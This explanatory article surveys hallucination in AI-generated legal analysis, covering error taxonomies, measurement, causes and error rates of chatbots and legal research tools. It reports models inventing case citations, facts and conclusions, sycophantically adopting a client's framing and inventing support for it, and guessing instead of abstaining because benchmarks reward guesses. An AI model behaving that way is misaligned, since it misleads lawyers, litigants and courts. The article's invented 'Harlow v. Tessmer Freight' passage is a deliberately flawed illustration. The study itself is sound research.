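# Hallucinated facts and unsupported conclusions in AI legal analysis, and how well automated filters, expert review and critic models catch them

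## What counts as a hallucination in legal analysis?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write legal analysis for lawyers and for people who represent themselves in court. Researchers call their output a hallucination when it states as fact or law something that is untrue or that its source does not support. The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers whose filings contained cases and quotations that ChatGPT had made up. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, regard such invention as only the simplest failure. A model can also get the facts of the dispute wrong, cite a real judgment for a point that is not in it, or reach a conclusion that its own premises do not support.

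The same errors occur in synthesised legal reasoning, which a model writes as training or test data for other models. The "case" is usually a scenario in the prompt, and a mistake ends up in the next model's training data instead of a court file.

### The parts of an analysis and of a citation

A legal analysis works out what the law requires in a particular situation. American law students learn to write one in four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion. The issue is the question to settle, such as whether someone appealed in time. The rule is the law that governs the issue, along with its authority, such as a statute, a procedural rule or an earlier judgment. The application step applies the rule to the facts, and the conclusion gives the result. Court opinions follow a looser version of this order. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024) describes a summary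 of the facts, followed by the core dispute, the smaller claims that make it up, and a conclusion.

Case citations follow a fixed format. In *Butner v. United States*, 440 U.S. 48, 55 (1979), the case name is followed by the reporter reference, which shows that the case begins on page 48 of volume 440 of the *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions. The number 55 is the pincite, the page containing the cited passage. A brief may add a quotation ("Property interests are created and defined by state law") and will normally also attribute a holding to the case, meaning the point of law that the court decided. The holding in *Butner* is that state law determines property rights in a bankrupt's estate unless a federal interest requires otherwise. A database lookup can confirm whether the name and reporter reference belong together, but checking the holding requires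 reading the opinion.

### Four errors in one passage

Suppose that a woman named Pruitt sues a haulage firm in federal court and loses. The court enters judgment on 3 March 2026, she files a notice of appeal on 24 March, and the file contains nothing else. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) allows 30 days from the entry of judgment in an ordinary civil case. Here is an invented answer of the kind a model might give to the question whether she appealed in time:

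> Pruitt's lawyer received the judgment on 9 March (a). Rule 4(a)(1)(A) allows 30 days from the day the losing side receives the judgment (b). The Ninth Circuit confirmed this reading in *Harlow v. Tessmer Freight*, 612 F.4th 1187, 1191 (9th Cir. 2025) (c). Pruitt filed within the 30 days, so the court of appeals must reverse the judgment (d).

- (a) is an invented case fact. The file is silent on when the lawyer received anything.
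- (b) is a misrepresented authority: the rule is real, but its clock starts at entry, not at receipt.
- (c) is a fabricated authority, since no such case exists.
- (d) is an unsupported conclusion. An appeal filed in time earns Pruitt a hearing, and nothing in the passage bears on whether she should win it.

The last error differs in kind from the other three. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, a critique of language models in legal practice, uses the distinction from logic between a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, and a sound one, whose premises are also true. Errors (a) to (c) make premises false, and a checker can find each of them by comparing a sentence with the file, the rule book or a case database. Error (d) would remain even if every premise were true, so a checker can't find it by looking up sources.

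The passage does answer the question correctly, since Pruitt filed 21 days after the judgment and was in time. A grader who looked only at that answer would pass the passage, even though it contains a false date, a false rule and a false case. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this "right answer, wrong reason" in *LexAgentHallu*, their test of legal agents (models that plan, search and use tools over several steps). They built the test to score all of an agent's steps as well as its final answer. They worked with licensed practitioners to define 27 classes of error, for questions mostly from Chinese law. The scheme distinguishes between invented facts, facts assigned to the wrong legal element, and invalid inference, and it has a class for material facts that the model leaves out. Omission is hard to fit into any definition of hallucination, because every sentence on the page may be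 true.

### Correctness and groundedness

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model. They count an answer as hallucinated if it contains wrong information or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. This definition covers both correctness, which is whether a statement is true and relevant to the question, and groundedness, which is whether its source supports it.

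The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) sorts correct answers into three groups. An answer is grounded if its key statements have valid references to relevant legal documents, ungrounded if they have no references, and misgrounded if it misrepresents the references or they do not apply. Magesh and colleagues count a misgrounded answer as a hallucination even if its statement of law is true, but treat an ungrounded one as merely incomplete.

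Computer scientists often use "grounded" in a weaker sense, for output that is faithful to the documents the model received. If a tool answers a question about Ohio law by retrieving a Texas judgment and summarising it accurately, the answer is grounded in this sense, although a lawyer would call it misgrounded. A check that compares the answer only with the retrieved text won't catch the error.

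The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", common in research on hallucination, cause similar problems. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) calls a hallucination intrinsic when the model distorts legal materials it was given. Hou and colleagues also give their models extracts from the cited cases, but they classify a conflict with those cases as extrinsic. Two error rates for "intrinsic hallucination" may therefore not be comparable.

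### Five ways for a citation to fail

Most measurements of hallucination in legal analysis focus on citations, which are the easiest part to isolate. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) derived five types of citation error from cases in which courts had dealt with AI-made mistakes.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | The citation leads to no real case | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
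| Mismatched name | The name and the reporter reference belong to different cases | The database number given for *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the point | A test item with "830 F.3d at 511" where the original brief had 514 |
| Misquotation | The quoted words do not appear in the case | A motion quoted a line about courts' power "to police themselves" that is not in the cited decision, *Chambers v. NASCO* |
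| Misrepresented content | The case exists but does not support the proposition | A brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on how precisely a plaintiff must identify defamatory words, a matter absent from the opinion |

One citation can fail in several of these ways at once. The non-existent case, the mismatched name and the misquotation are all forms of fabricated authority, because the thing cited does not exist as cited. Misrepresented content corresponds to misrepresented authority. A wrong page falls somewhere between the two, and people made this mistake before AI did. The checking system that Liu and colleagues tested found more than ten human citation errors in briefs from before 2022. The scheme does not cover invented case facts or unsupported conclusions, so a brief could pass on all five counts and still misstate who signed the contract.

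When Liu and colleagues measure how often models hallucinate, they narrow the definition further and count only the first two types. They describe the result as a conservative lower bound. The narrower definition makes the count more reliable, because two people checking whether a citation matches an entry in a legal database will normally agree. In a 2024 study that Mik discusses, Dahl and colleagues similarly asked models only questions with a checkable answer, such as which court decided a case.

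Definitions also differ in the unit they count. Liu and colleagues count citations, Magesh and colleagues count whole answers, and Zhou and colleagues count complete runs of an agent. A brief with one bad citation among twenty has an error rate of 5% if the unit is the citation and 100% if it is the whole document.

### Hallucination as a failure of legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that even a perfect citation check would test the wrong thing. What matters, in their view, is whether the law licenses the claim, a relation they call legal warrant. They write it as *W(c, a, k)*, where *c* is a claim, *a* an authority and *k* the legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The claim has warrant if the authority

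1. exists,
2. supports the claim,
3. applies in that context,
4. is current on that date, and
5. has the standing that the answer gives it.

A dissenting opinion presented as binding law fails the fifth condition. The test covers only consequential claims, which are those whose truth or falsity could plausibly change what the user does, what she risks or whether she needs a lawyer.

Their main example uses the appeal rule from Pruitt's case. A user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A). The rule exists and concerns deadlines for civil appeals, so the answer passes checks for existence and relevance. A sentence-by-sentence comparison with the source would also show at least partial support, because the rule sets a 30-day period. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when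 the United States or a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong for this user, though nearly the same answer would be right for someone who had lost to a private company. If she believed it on day 40, she might give up an appeal she could still file.

To record cases like this one, Taranukhin and Shwartz replace the choice between "supported" and "unsupported" with seven labels. Three are for claims with direct, inferential or partial support. The other four are for claims that the source contradicts, claims it doesn't address, claims for which it is out of scope, and claims on which the law is unsettled. They score separately whether the model chose a suitable kind of response. Without that second score, a model that refused every question would look flawless, because it would never make an unwarranted claim.

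The evidence for the proposal is thin, as the paper acknowledges. The pilot used six prompts and three answers to each, all written by hand, which yielded 42 labelled pairs of claim and authority. It did not test a deployed model. Every authority named was deliberately real and on topic, so the pilot demonstrates that warrant can fail even when an authority passes checks for existence and relevance, but not how often that happens in practice. Another objection is the expert time required, which the paper roughly estimates at 125 to 250 hours for a set of 250 prompts, with more for hard items. The paper accepts that the case for this extra work would weaken if warrant labels rarely changed the verdict that simpler measures give.

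Warrant describes well what a lawyer needs from an analysis. The narrow definition is still used for measurement because it can be checked against a database, while several of the five conditions require legal judgement. A system can therefore have a low hallucination rate under the narrow definition and still have a high rate of unwarranted claims.

### When a difference is not an error

Calling a legal statement warranted assumes that someone can tell a good statement of law from a bad one, and Mik doubts that this is always possible. There is one answer to whether a case exists or when a court decided it, but there are often several to how a court should resolve a contested question, and two eminent judges can start from the same law and reach different conclusions. For such questions, Mik would replace "correct" with "feasible", meaning within the range of positions that the law allows,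 and would keep the word "hallucination" for statements that someone can check. She adds that experienced lawyers will notice more suspect statements than students or laypeople, so a count of hallucinations depends partly on who does the counting.

Taranukhin and Shwartz answer that disagreement should itself be labeled. A model should earn credit for reporting that authorities conflict and lose credit for presenting one side as settled law. An argument for changing the law can have warrant even if it loses in court, as long as the model marks it as an argument and discloses the authority against it. This approach addresses open disagreement among experts, but it helps less when the available annotators share a mistaken view.

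Hou and colleagues met the problem in a concrete form. In their task a model receives a real court opinion up to a certain point, together with extracts from the cases that the next paragraph must cite, and writes that paragraph. The usual way to score such output is by its overlap with what the judge wrote. They object that a valid analysis can take many shapes, and they use the neutral word "gap" for any difference between the two texts. Gaps fall into three groups:

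- Intrinsic gaps are failures to follow the instructions or the context, such as repetition, informal style, wrong citation format, or starting the document over from the top.
- A target mismatch is a different but acceptable arrangement, for example discussing three cases one by one where the judge listed them in a row behind a single point.
- A citation content mismatch covers false claims about a cited case, errors that come from poor retrieval, and citations that the model has invented or wrongly left out.

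Only the first and third groups count as hallucination. This definition is broad in that it includes paragraphs that merely repeat themselves or break the style guide, but it is lenient in another respect.

Their worked example shows how much the classification depends on the annotator. A creditor in a Puerto Rico bankruptcy claimed interest on $3,000 that he had paid for an option to buy land. The judge's paragraph only listed a treatise and three cases. The model discussed each case, and the annotator recorded only a target mismatch. But the model cited one of the cases, 117 B.R. 15, for the proposition that bankruptcy leaves a creditor's right to interest intact, while the extract supplied to it concerns a mortgage lender's right to collect rents. A stricter annotator could fairly call that misrepresented authority.

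### Measuring a check

Four figures describe how well a check performs under any definition of hallucination. For example, a set of 200 citations might contain 20 faulty and 180 sound ones, and a check might flag 25 of the 200.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Passed | 5 | 170 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the check catches, 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, 15 of 25, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the check wrongly flags, 10 of 180, or about 5.6%. Removing everything flagged leaves 5 faulty citations among 175, a residual defect rate of about 2.9%. Many papers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 67% here.

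Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose the same check runs on 2,000 citations, including the same 20 faulty ones, and its false alarm rate is unchanged. It flags 15 of the faulty citations and 110 sound ones, so its precision drops from 60% to 12%. Test sets tend to contain a high proportion of errors. Liu and colleagues, for example, planted errors in half of their brief excerpts and note that this does not reflect the rate in real documents. A check's precision on such a set will be higher than its precision on mostly sound filings.

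All these figures need an answer key, which for legal material usually comes from people. Agreement coefficients measure how much those people agree beyond what chance would produce. The most common one for two raters is Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two lawyers review the 200 citations and each marks 20 as faulty, but their selections overlap on only 12. They also agree that 172 are sound, which makes 184 agreements in all, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is much lower than the raw 92% because most of the agreement was on citations that nobody would have questioned.

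Taranukhin and Shwartz ask researchers to report rater agreement separately for each dimension of a judgement, because they expect raters to agree far more often on whether a source exists than on whether it supports an inference. Even a high kappa does not show that the ratings are correct, because two lawyers who both overlook a misread case still agree about it.

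## Why do language models invent facts, authorities and conclusions?

The invented date, rule, case and conclusion in the Pruitt example could each have a different cause. Some causes lie in how developers train a model, others in the question or in the documents a search tool supplies. The evidence includes mathematical proofs about training and scoring, and experiments on how models respond to particular questions, but some explanations are still conjecture when applied to legal work.

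### Facts that appear once in the training data

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that good prediction leads to some invention even if those documents contain no errors. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule or pattern. The name of the judge who signed a minor district court order is such a fact. The argument runs as follows:

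1. Take 1,000 statements of arbitrary facts, 200 of which appear exactly once. A standard statistical tool, the Good–Turing estimate, uses that share to predict how often the next statement from the same source will be new. Here the answer is about 20%.
2. A calibrated model gives probabilities that match real frequencies, like a forecaster who is right to expect rain on 30% of the days when she puts the chance at 30%. Such a model will devote about 20% of its output to statements that were not in its training data.
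3. Nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

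where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the data, *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and *δ* measures miscalibration. For birthdays *w* is 364. If *s* is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million. But if a question has only one wrong answer, such as whether a court affirmed or reversed, the term 2/*w* equals 2 and the bound is empty. It matters for names, dates and page numbers.

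Both proofs assume error-free training data, and the 2025 version also assumes that there is only one way to state each fact. Relaxing either assumption would probably raise the error rate. The proofs also rely on the model being calibrated, but the training that follows pretraining tends to weaken calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that stage and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, those that have had only pretraining. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

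The argument applies less well to case citations. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles usually appear many times in training data, so there is no purely statistical reason why a model must invent them. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model has to store many other kinds of fact. Published appellate opinions also usually appear many times, because databases reproduce them and later courts cite them. The bound probably applies better to an unpublished trial court order that nobody has cited, or to the exact page on which a sentence appears.

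Models' errors in practice are broadly consistent with this. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put more than 800,000 queries to four models from 2023, using 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts. The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. Within the Supreme Court, errors fell as a case's prominence in the citation network rose, and for three of the models they fell sharply above the 90th percentile. Among the federal appeals courts, however, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Prominence is also only a stand-in for how often a case appears in training data, which the study did not count.

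Miao and Kearns (2025) studied the theory more directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They used artificial training sets of statements about films and drew only qualitative conclusions. The evidence for law therefore consists of a proof about idealised base models and a correlation in real ones. This cause should produce false details about obscure cases and, less certainly, fabricated authorities.

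### Scoring that rewards a guess

Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to its best guess at a case's name. If a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting ignorance.

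Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 1.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero on a test of factual questions with stated penalties of three and nine points, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

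The proof covers only the scoring rule. The rule plausibly also shapes the models, because developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods. But these papers report no experiment that trained one model under each scoring rule and compared the results.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models guess at legal holdings. He used CaseHOLD, a test in which a model reads an excerpt from an opinion and chooses which of five holdings the court attributed to a cited case. He replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 items with a similarly worded one from another case, and added the option "none of these" to every item. Six text-generating models still picked a holding, and so misrepresented the cited case, in 38% to 86% of the items with no correct holding. In an item about *In re Bernal*, all six picked the same wrong holding.

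Demir ran the models at their lowest available reasoning settings, so the figures may not hold for slower and more expensive settings. The most cautious system in the study, which returns probabilities instead of text, picked a wrong holding in 30% of these items, but it also declined 26% of the items that did have a correct answer. None of the text-generating models declined more than 8% of those. A lawyer might accept this tradeoff, since a needless "none of these" means she has to look up the holding herself, while a wrong holding can end up in a brief.

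### The fixed form of citations

The invented citation in the Pruitt passage, *Harlow v. Tessmer Freight*, 612 F.4th 1187, looks real because it follows the standard format. A model can learn that format from the many citations in its training data, but it has to store each pairing of case name, volume and page separately because the format doesn't determine which ones belong together. Kalai and colleagues draw the same distinction more generally, noting that pretrained models make few errors on recurring patterns such as spelling and many on one-off details. A model is therefore likely to get the form of a citation right much more often than its content.

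Rewarding citations can make this worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that was rewarded for citations during training, which raised its average from 0.056 to 0.609 citations per answer. On one set of 84 test items, the trained model produced 12 case names, all of which passed a format check. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" closely resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*. *Better Call Reward* does not call these names hallucinations before someone has looked them up, since a name like "Shoe v. Washington" may be the end of a correct citation to *International Shoe Co. v. Washington*.

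A near miss like "Bowers v. Hardy" suggests that models assemble false citations from pieces of real ones. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets false academic references similarly, citing one that seemed to combine several real entries with made-up details. Dahl and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked models who had written Supreme Court opinions. The models named a few justices far too often, with Llama 2 favouring Joseph Story and PaLM 2 favouring John McLean.

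Kalai and Vempala dispute the popular explanation that models invent authorities because they write one word at a time and, having produced "as the court held in", must supply a name. They argue that writing word by word makes no statistical difference, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be described as a series of next-word predictions. They allow that computational limits might still make some openings hard to finish truthfully. They also note that writers of training text seldom break off mid-sentence to admit they don't know something, and briefs surely contain fewer such admissions than most writing. The explanation of how models assemble false citations is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one. The resulting errors are fabricated authorities, mismatched names and wrong page numbers.

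### False premises in the question

A user's question may contain the error. If Pruitt asked why the Ninth Circuit starts the appeal clock when the lawyer receives the judgment, a model could explain a rule that doesn't exist. Dahl and colleagues tested this by asking models about a judge's dissent in a case where the judge had not dissented, and about the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. Models often answered as if the premise were true, and did so more often for the overruling question. Llama 2 rejected almost every false premise, but many of its rejections claimed that the case or the justice did not exist.

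Tools built for lawyers can fail in the same way. According to *Hallucination-Free?*, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI did not correct a user's question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the majority in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States. The tool also added more false information about the case.

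Newer models are better at rejecting false premises, but they still accept some. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) included 51 questions with false premises about Islamic law, and GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted 18% to 25% of them, or roughly 9 to 13. Adding worked examples to the prompt seems to have made models more likely to accept a false premise when they lacked the exact knowledge.

In practice, the premise is often a client's whole account of a dispute. *DLawBench* (2026) has models play the lawyer in simulated consultations and compares their advice with both the client's story and the court record. Some models adopted the client's framing without testing it, or invented support for a theory that favoured the client. Their advice could sound attentive and competent even though it relied on an unchecked version of events.

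These experiments are stronger evidence of the behaviour than of its cause. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) attributes such agreement to reinforcement learning from human feedback, training in which people's preferences between answers guide the model, but this explanation comes from research on models in general. When a question rests on a false premise, a model also cannot both accept the question as posed and state the law accurately. Depending on the premise, a model that accepts it invents a case fact, misrepresents an authority or draws an unsupported conclusion.

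### Errors when the model has sources

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search, was meant to solve much of this problem and does lower error rates, but not to zero. *Hallucination-Free?* gives several reasons why law is a difficult field for it.

Most search systems look for text that resembles the question, but a legal source with similar wording may not apply, because it comes from another state or predates an amendment. A search about appeal deadlines could easily return the 30-day rule without the 60-day exception for cases against the government. Even if the search finds both, the model may follow the general rule, because its training data probably contained far more text about it. Sometimes no single passage contains the answer, because the law has developed over several decisions or because no court has considered the question.

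A related error is presenting overruled law as current. Under *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), courts judged abortion restrictions by whether they placed an "undue burden" on the woman, until the Supreme Court overruled the case in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). LexisNexis's research tool, Lexis+ AI, still gave the undue burden test as current law after *Dobbs*. The text of *Casey* closely matches a question about abortion restrictions, and nothing in the opinion shows that it was later overruled.

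A model working from memory can make the same mistake simply because its training data is out of date. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, an overview in an online legal journal, describes how OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine in an administrative law exam. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, after the model's training data ended in May.

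Systems can also favour frequently cited precedents over those that fit the context. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* cites research on this "Matthew effect".

A model can find the right document and still misrepresent it, as the bankruptcy example from *Gaps or Hallucinations?* showed. Westlaw's AI tool went further and described a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The paragraph supposedly made certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning a court has no power to excuse a late filing. In *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004), the Supreme Court had held that deadlines under a related provision were not jurisdictional.

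Models can also invent facts when information is missing. LLRX describes a test by Anna Guo and Arthur Souza Rodrigues that used a contract with the cap on liability blacked out. AI tools made up an answer instead of reporting that the figure was missing. They invented this case fact even though the contract was in the prompt.

Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a source it has been given, because a system could check each statement against the source and discard those that conflict. Kalai and colleagues add that the incentive to guess remains whenever a search doesn't produce a confident answer. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) was designed partly to test models when retrieval is absent, incomplete or ineffective and they have to produce citations from memory.

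The errors in the commercial tools were documented in 2024. Their causes are less certain, because the products are closed and an outsider usually can't tell whether the search or the writing step failed. The tools typically misrepresent authority, often by applying a real rule in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

### Drift over long reasoning

A model generates each word or part of a word from all the text before it, including its own earlier sentences. A memo on Pruitt's appeal might say on its first page that her lawyer *presumably* received the judgment on 9 March. Three pages later it might say that the deadline ran from 9 March *because* the lawyer received the judgment that day. The memo now states the assumption as fact, and every step after it may be valid. Such drift would produce invented case facts and, through them, conclusions that the record doesn't support.

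For legal analysis, the idea that models drift into error as they reason at length is best treated as a conjecture. Kalai and colleagues mention "snowballing effects" in a list of causes from earlier research but do not test them. Evidence about longer reasoning in general is mixed. Kalai and colleagues observe that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, can reliably count the letters in a word by spelling it out, a task on which DeepSeek-V3 fails. But Demir cites a study of twenty datasets in which training for reasoning sometimes made models worse at abstaining. He also cites legal research in which reasoning models spent more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. Drift could explain that pattern, but so could hard questions that take longer and go wrong more often.

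### Reasoning towards a known outcome

Developers who want synthesised legal reasoning may give a model the facts and result of a real judgment and ask it to write the analysis in between. This can push the model towards inventing whatever is needed to reach that result, even though starting from a correct result seems like a safeguard.

Suppose the court of appeals dismissed Pruitt's appeal because she never paid the filing fee. The model receives the words "appeal dismissed" and the file, which does not mention the fee. The file shows that she filed her notice 21 days after the judgment, within the 30-day limit. Lawyers often argue towards a chosen result, but they have to use the facts in the record. The model could instead reach the known result by moving the judgment to an earlier date, which is an invented case fact. It could also apply the 14-day limit for defendants in federal criminal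 cases, which is a misrepresented authority. Or it could recite the correct dates and rule but still declare the appeal late, which is an unsupported conclusion.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Demir cites a study in which researchers told models to stop if an argument had no factual basis, and most produced arguments anyway. In *DLawBench*, models invented support for clients' theories, which looks similar, except that they were supporting the outcome a client wanted rather than one a court had reached. Neither finding comes from a task in which a model is given a judgment's result and must explain it, so applying them to that task is an inference.

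If the inference is right, it matters for filtering training data. As a precaution, developers often keep only the analyses whose conclusion matches the real judgment. But when the model already has the result, almost every analysis will pass, including the one that changed the date.

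## How often do these errors occur?

Court records don't show how often these errors occur. Demir cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, but nobody knows how many other filings relied on AI without error, or contained errors that no one noticed. Error rates come from controlled tests, in which researchers give a model a fixed set of questions and check what it writes. The rates range from about 1% to nearly 99%, partly because researchers tested different models, asked different questions and counted different things.

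### From early chatbots to legal research tools

Dahl and colleagues tested four models from 2023 with questions of increasing difficulty about randomly chosen federal cases. The easiest questions covered basic facts, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. Harder questions involved supplying a quotation or identifying whether the court had affirmed or reversed, and the hardest involved identifying what the case held or whether it agreed with another. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions with a recorded answer, and Llama 2 on 88%. The models did hardly better than guessing when asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed.

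The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. All four were overconfident. GPT-4's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 19 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for PaLM 2, which made more errors.

No database records the correct answer to a question about a holding, so Dahl and colleagues asked each such question twice, with some randomness in the output, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but the method misses cases where both answers are wrong and consistent. It therefore gives only a minimum rate, which was 63% for central holdings. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers by hand against Westlaw and found hallucinations in 258 (86%). If the 300 are typical, the true rate was well above the minimum.

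In ordinary use, the model selects which cases to cite, and these may be ones it has memorized well. In *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (2023), Savelka, Ashley and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain how courts had interpreted 42 phrases from federal statutes, such as "navigation equipment" in a law on shipping. A large majority of the cases it cited were real, but the annotators could not trace some, and GPT-4 had often made up the contents of the real ones.

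Savelka and colleagues then added sentences from judgments that defined or discussed each phrase. The two annotators, both legal scholars and co-authors of the paper, found no fabricated or misrepresented cases in the resulting explanations, so retrieval seemed to have eliminated both errors.

The test conditions were favourable, though, because the added sentences were those an ideal search would have returned. People had sorted 26,959 sentences by hand, and GPT-4 received only those from the most useful category. Even so, one explanation relied on a dissenting opinion, another on an overturned case, and some on decisions that interpreted the same term in a different law. Savelka and colleagues blamed the search component for these errors and did not count them as hallucinations, although a lawyer would call many of them misgrounded.

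Legal publishers soon made similar claims for their own products. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval in Westlaw's AI tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested that tool and two others between March and May 2024 with 202 questions. They had publicly registered the questions in advance so that they could not choose them to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

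LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions, incomplete answers to 18% and hallucinated answers to 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%. One of its answers described the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it did not fully answer 62% of the questions. Among the questions each tool did fully answer, about half of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

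Westlaw gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Because a single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated, Westlaw's longer answers had more chances to fail. The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth rater, who had only the written criteria, reviewed 48 answers and agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77).

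### Later tests of commercial tools

The 2024 figures describe products that the publishers have since changed or replaced. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the 2024 study does not cover LexisNexis's Protégé or Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. The study also predates some of the tasks that vendors now advertise. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes Westlaw and LexisNexis tools that compare the statutes of all fifty states, but notes that few technical details are available.

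*VLAIR*, an independent test published by the benchmarking company Vals AI in October 2025, compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. An answer counted as accurate only if it had no incorrect elements. LawSites reported in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) that the four products scored within four points of each other, so the specialised tools had little or no lead over ChatGPT.

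Alexi's own press release, carried by Business Wire, reports 80% accuracy for Alexi and 71% for the lawyers. Taken at face value, these figures imply error rates of 20% and 29%, so legal research done without the tool also contains errors. They don't show that lawyers hallucinate more, because the accuracy score doesn't separate misreading a statute from inventing one.

The test also provides little evidence about the most widely used products because, as Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor had taken part but did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors tend to withhold poor results, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs. An earlier Vals report, from February 2025, did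 include CoCounsel, but it covered tasks such as summarising and extracting information from documents and left legal research for later. Neither report therefore shows whether the leading research tools have improved on the 2024 error rates of 17% to 33%.

### False citations in drafted documents

The evidence of change over time is better for general chatbots. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, released between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found AI-made errors. Each model had been the default for free ChatGPT users, so people representing themselves in court were likely to use it. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and Liu and colleagues checked all of them in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

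GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001), which suggests that newer models won't necessarily invent fewer cases. The experiment doesn't establish what caused the rise, and it includes no model from 2026.

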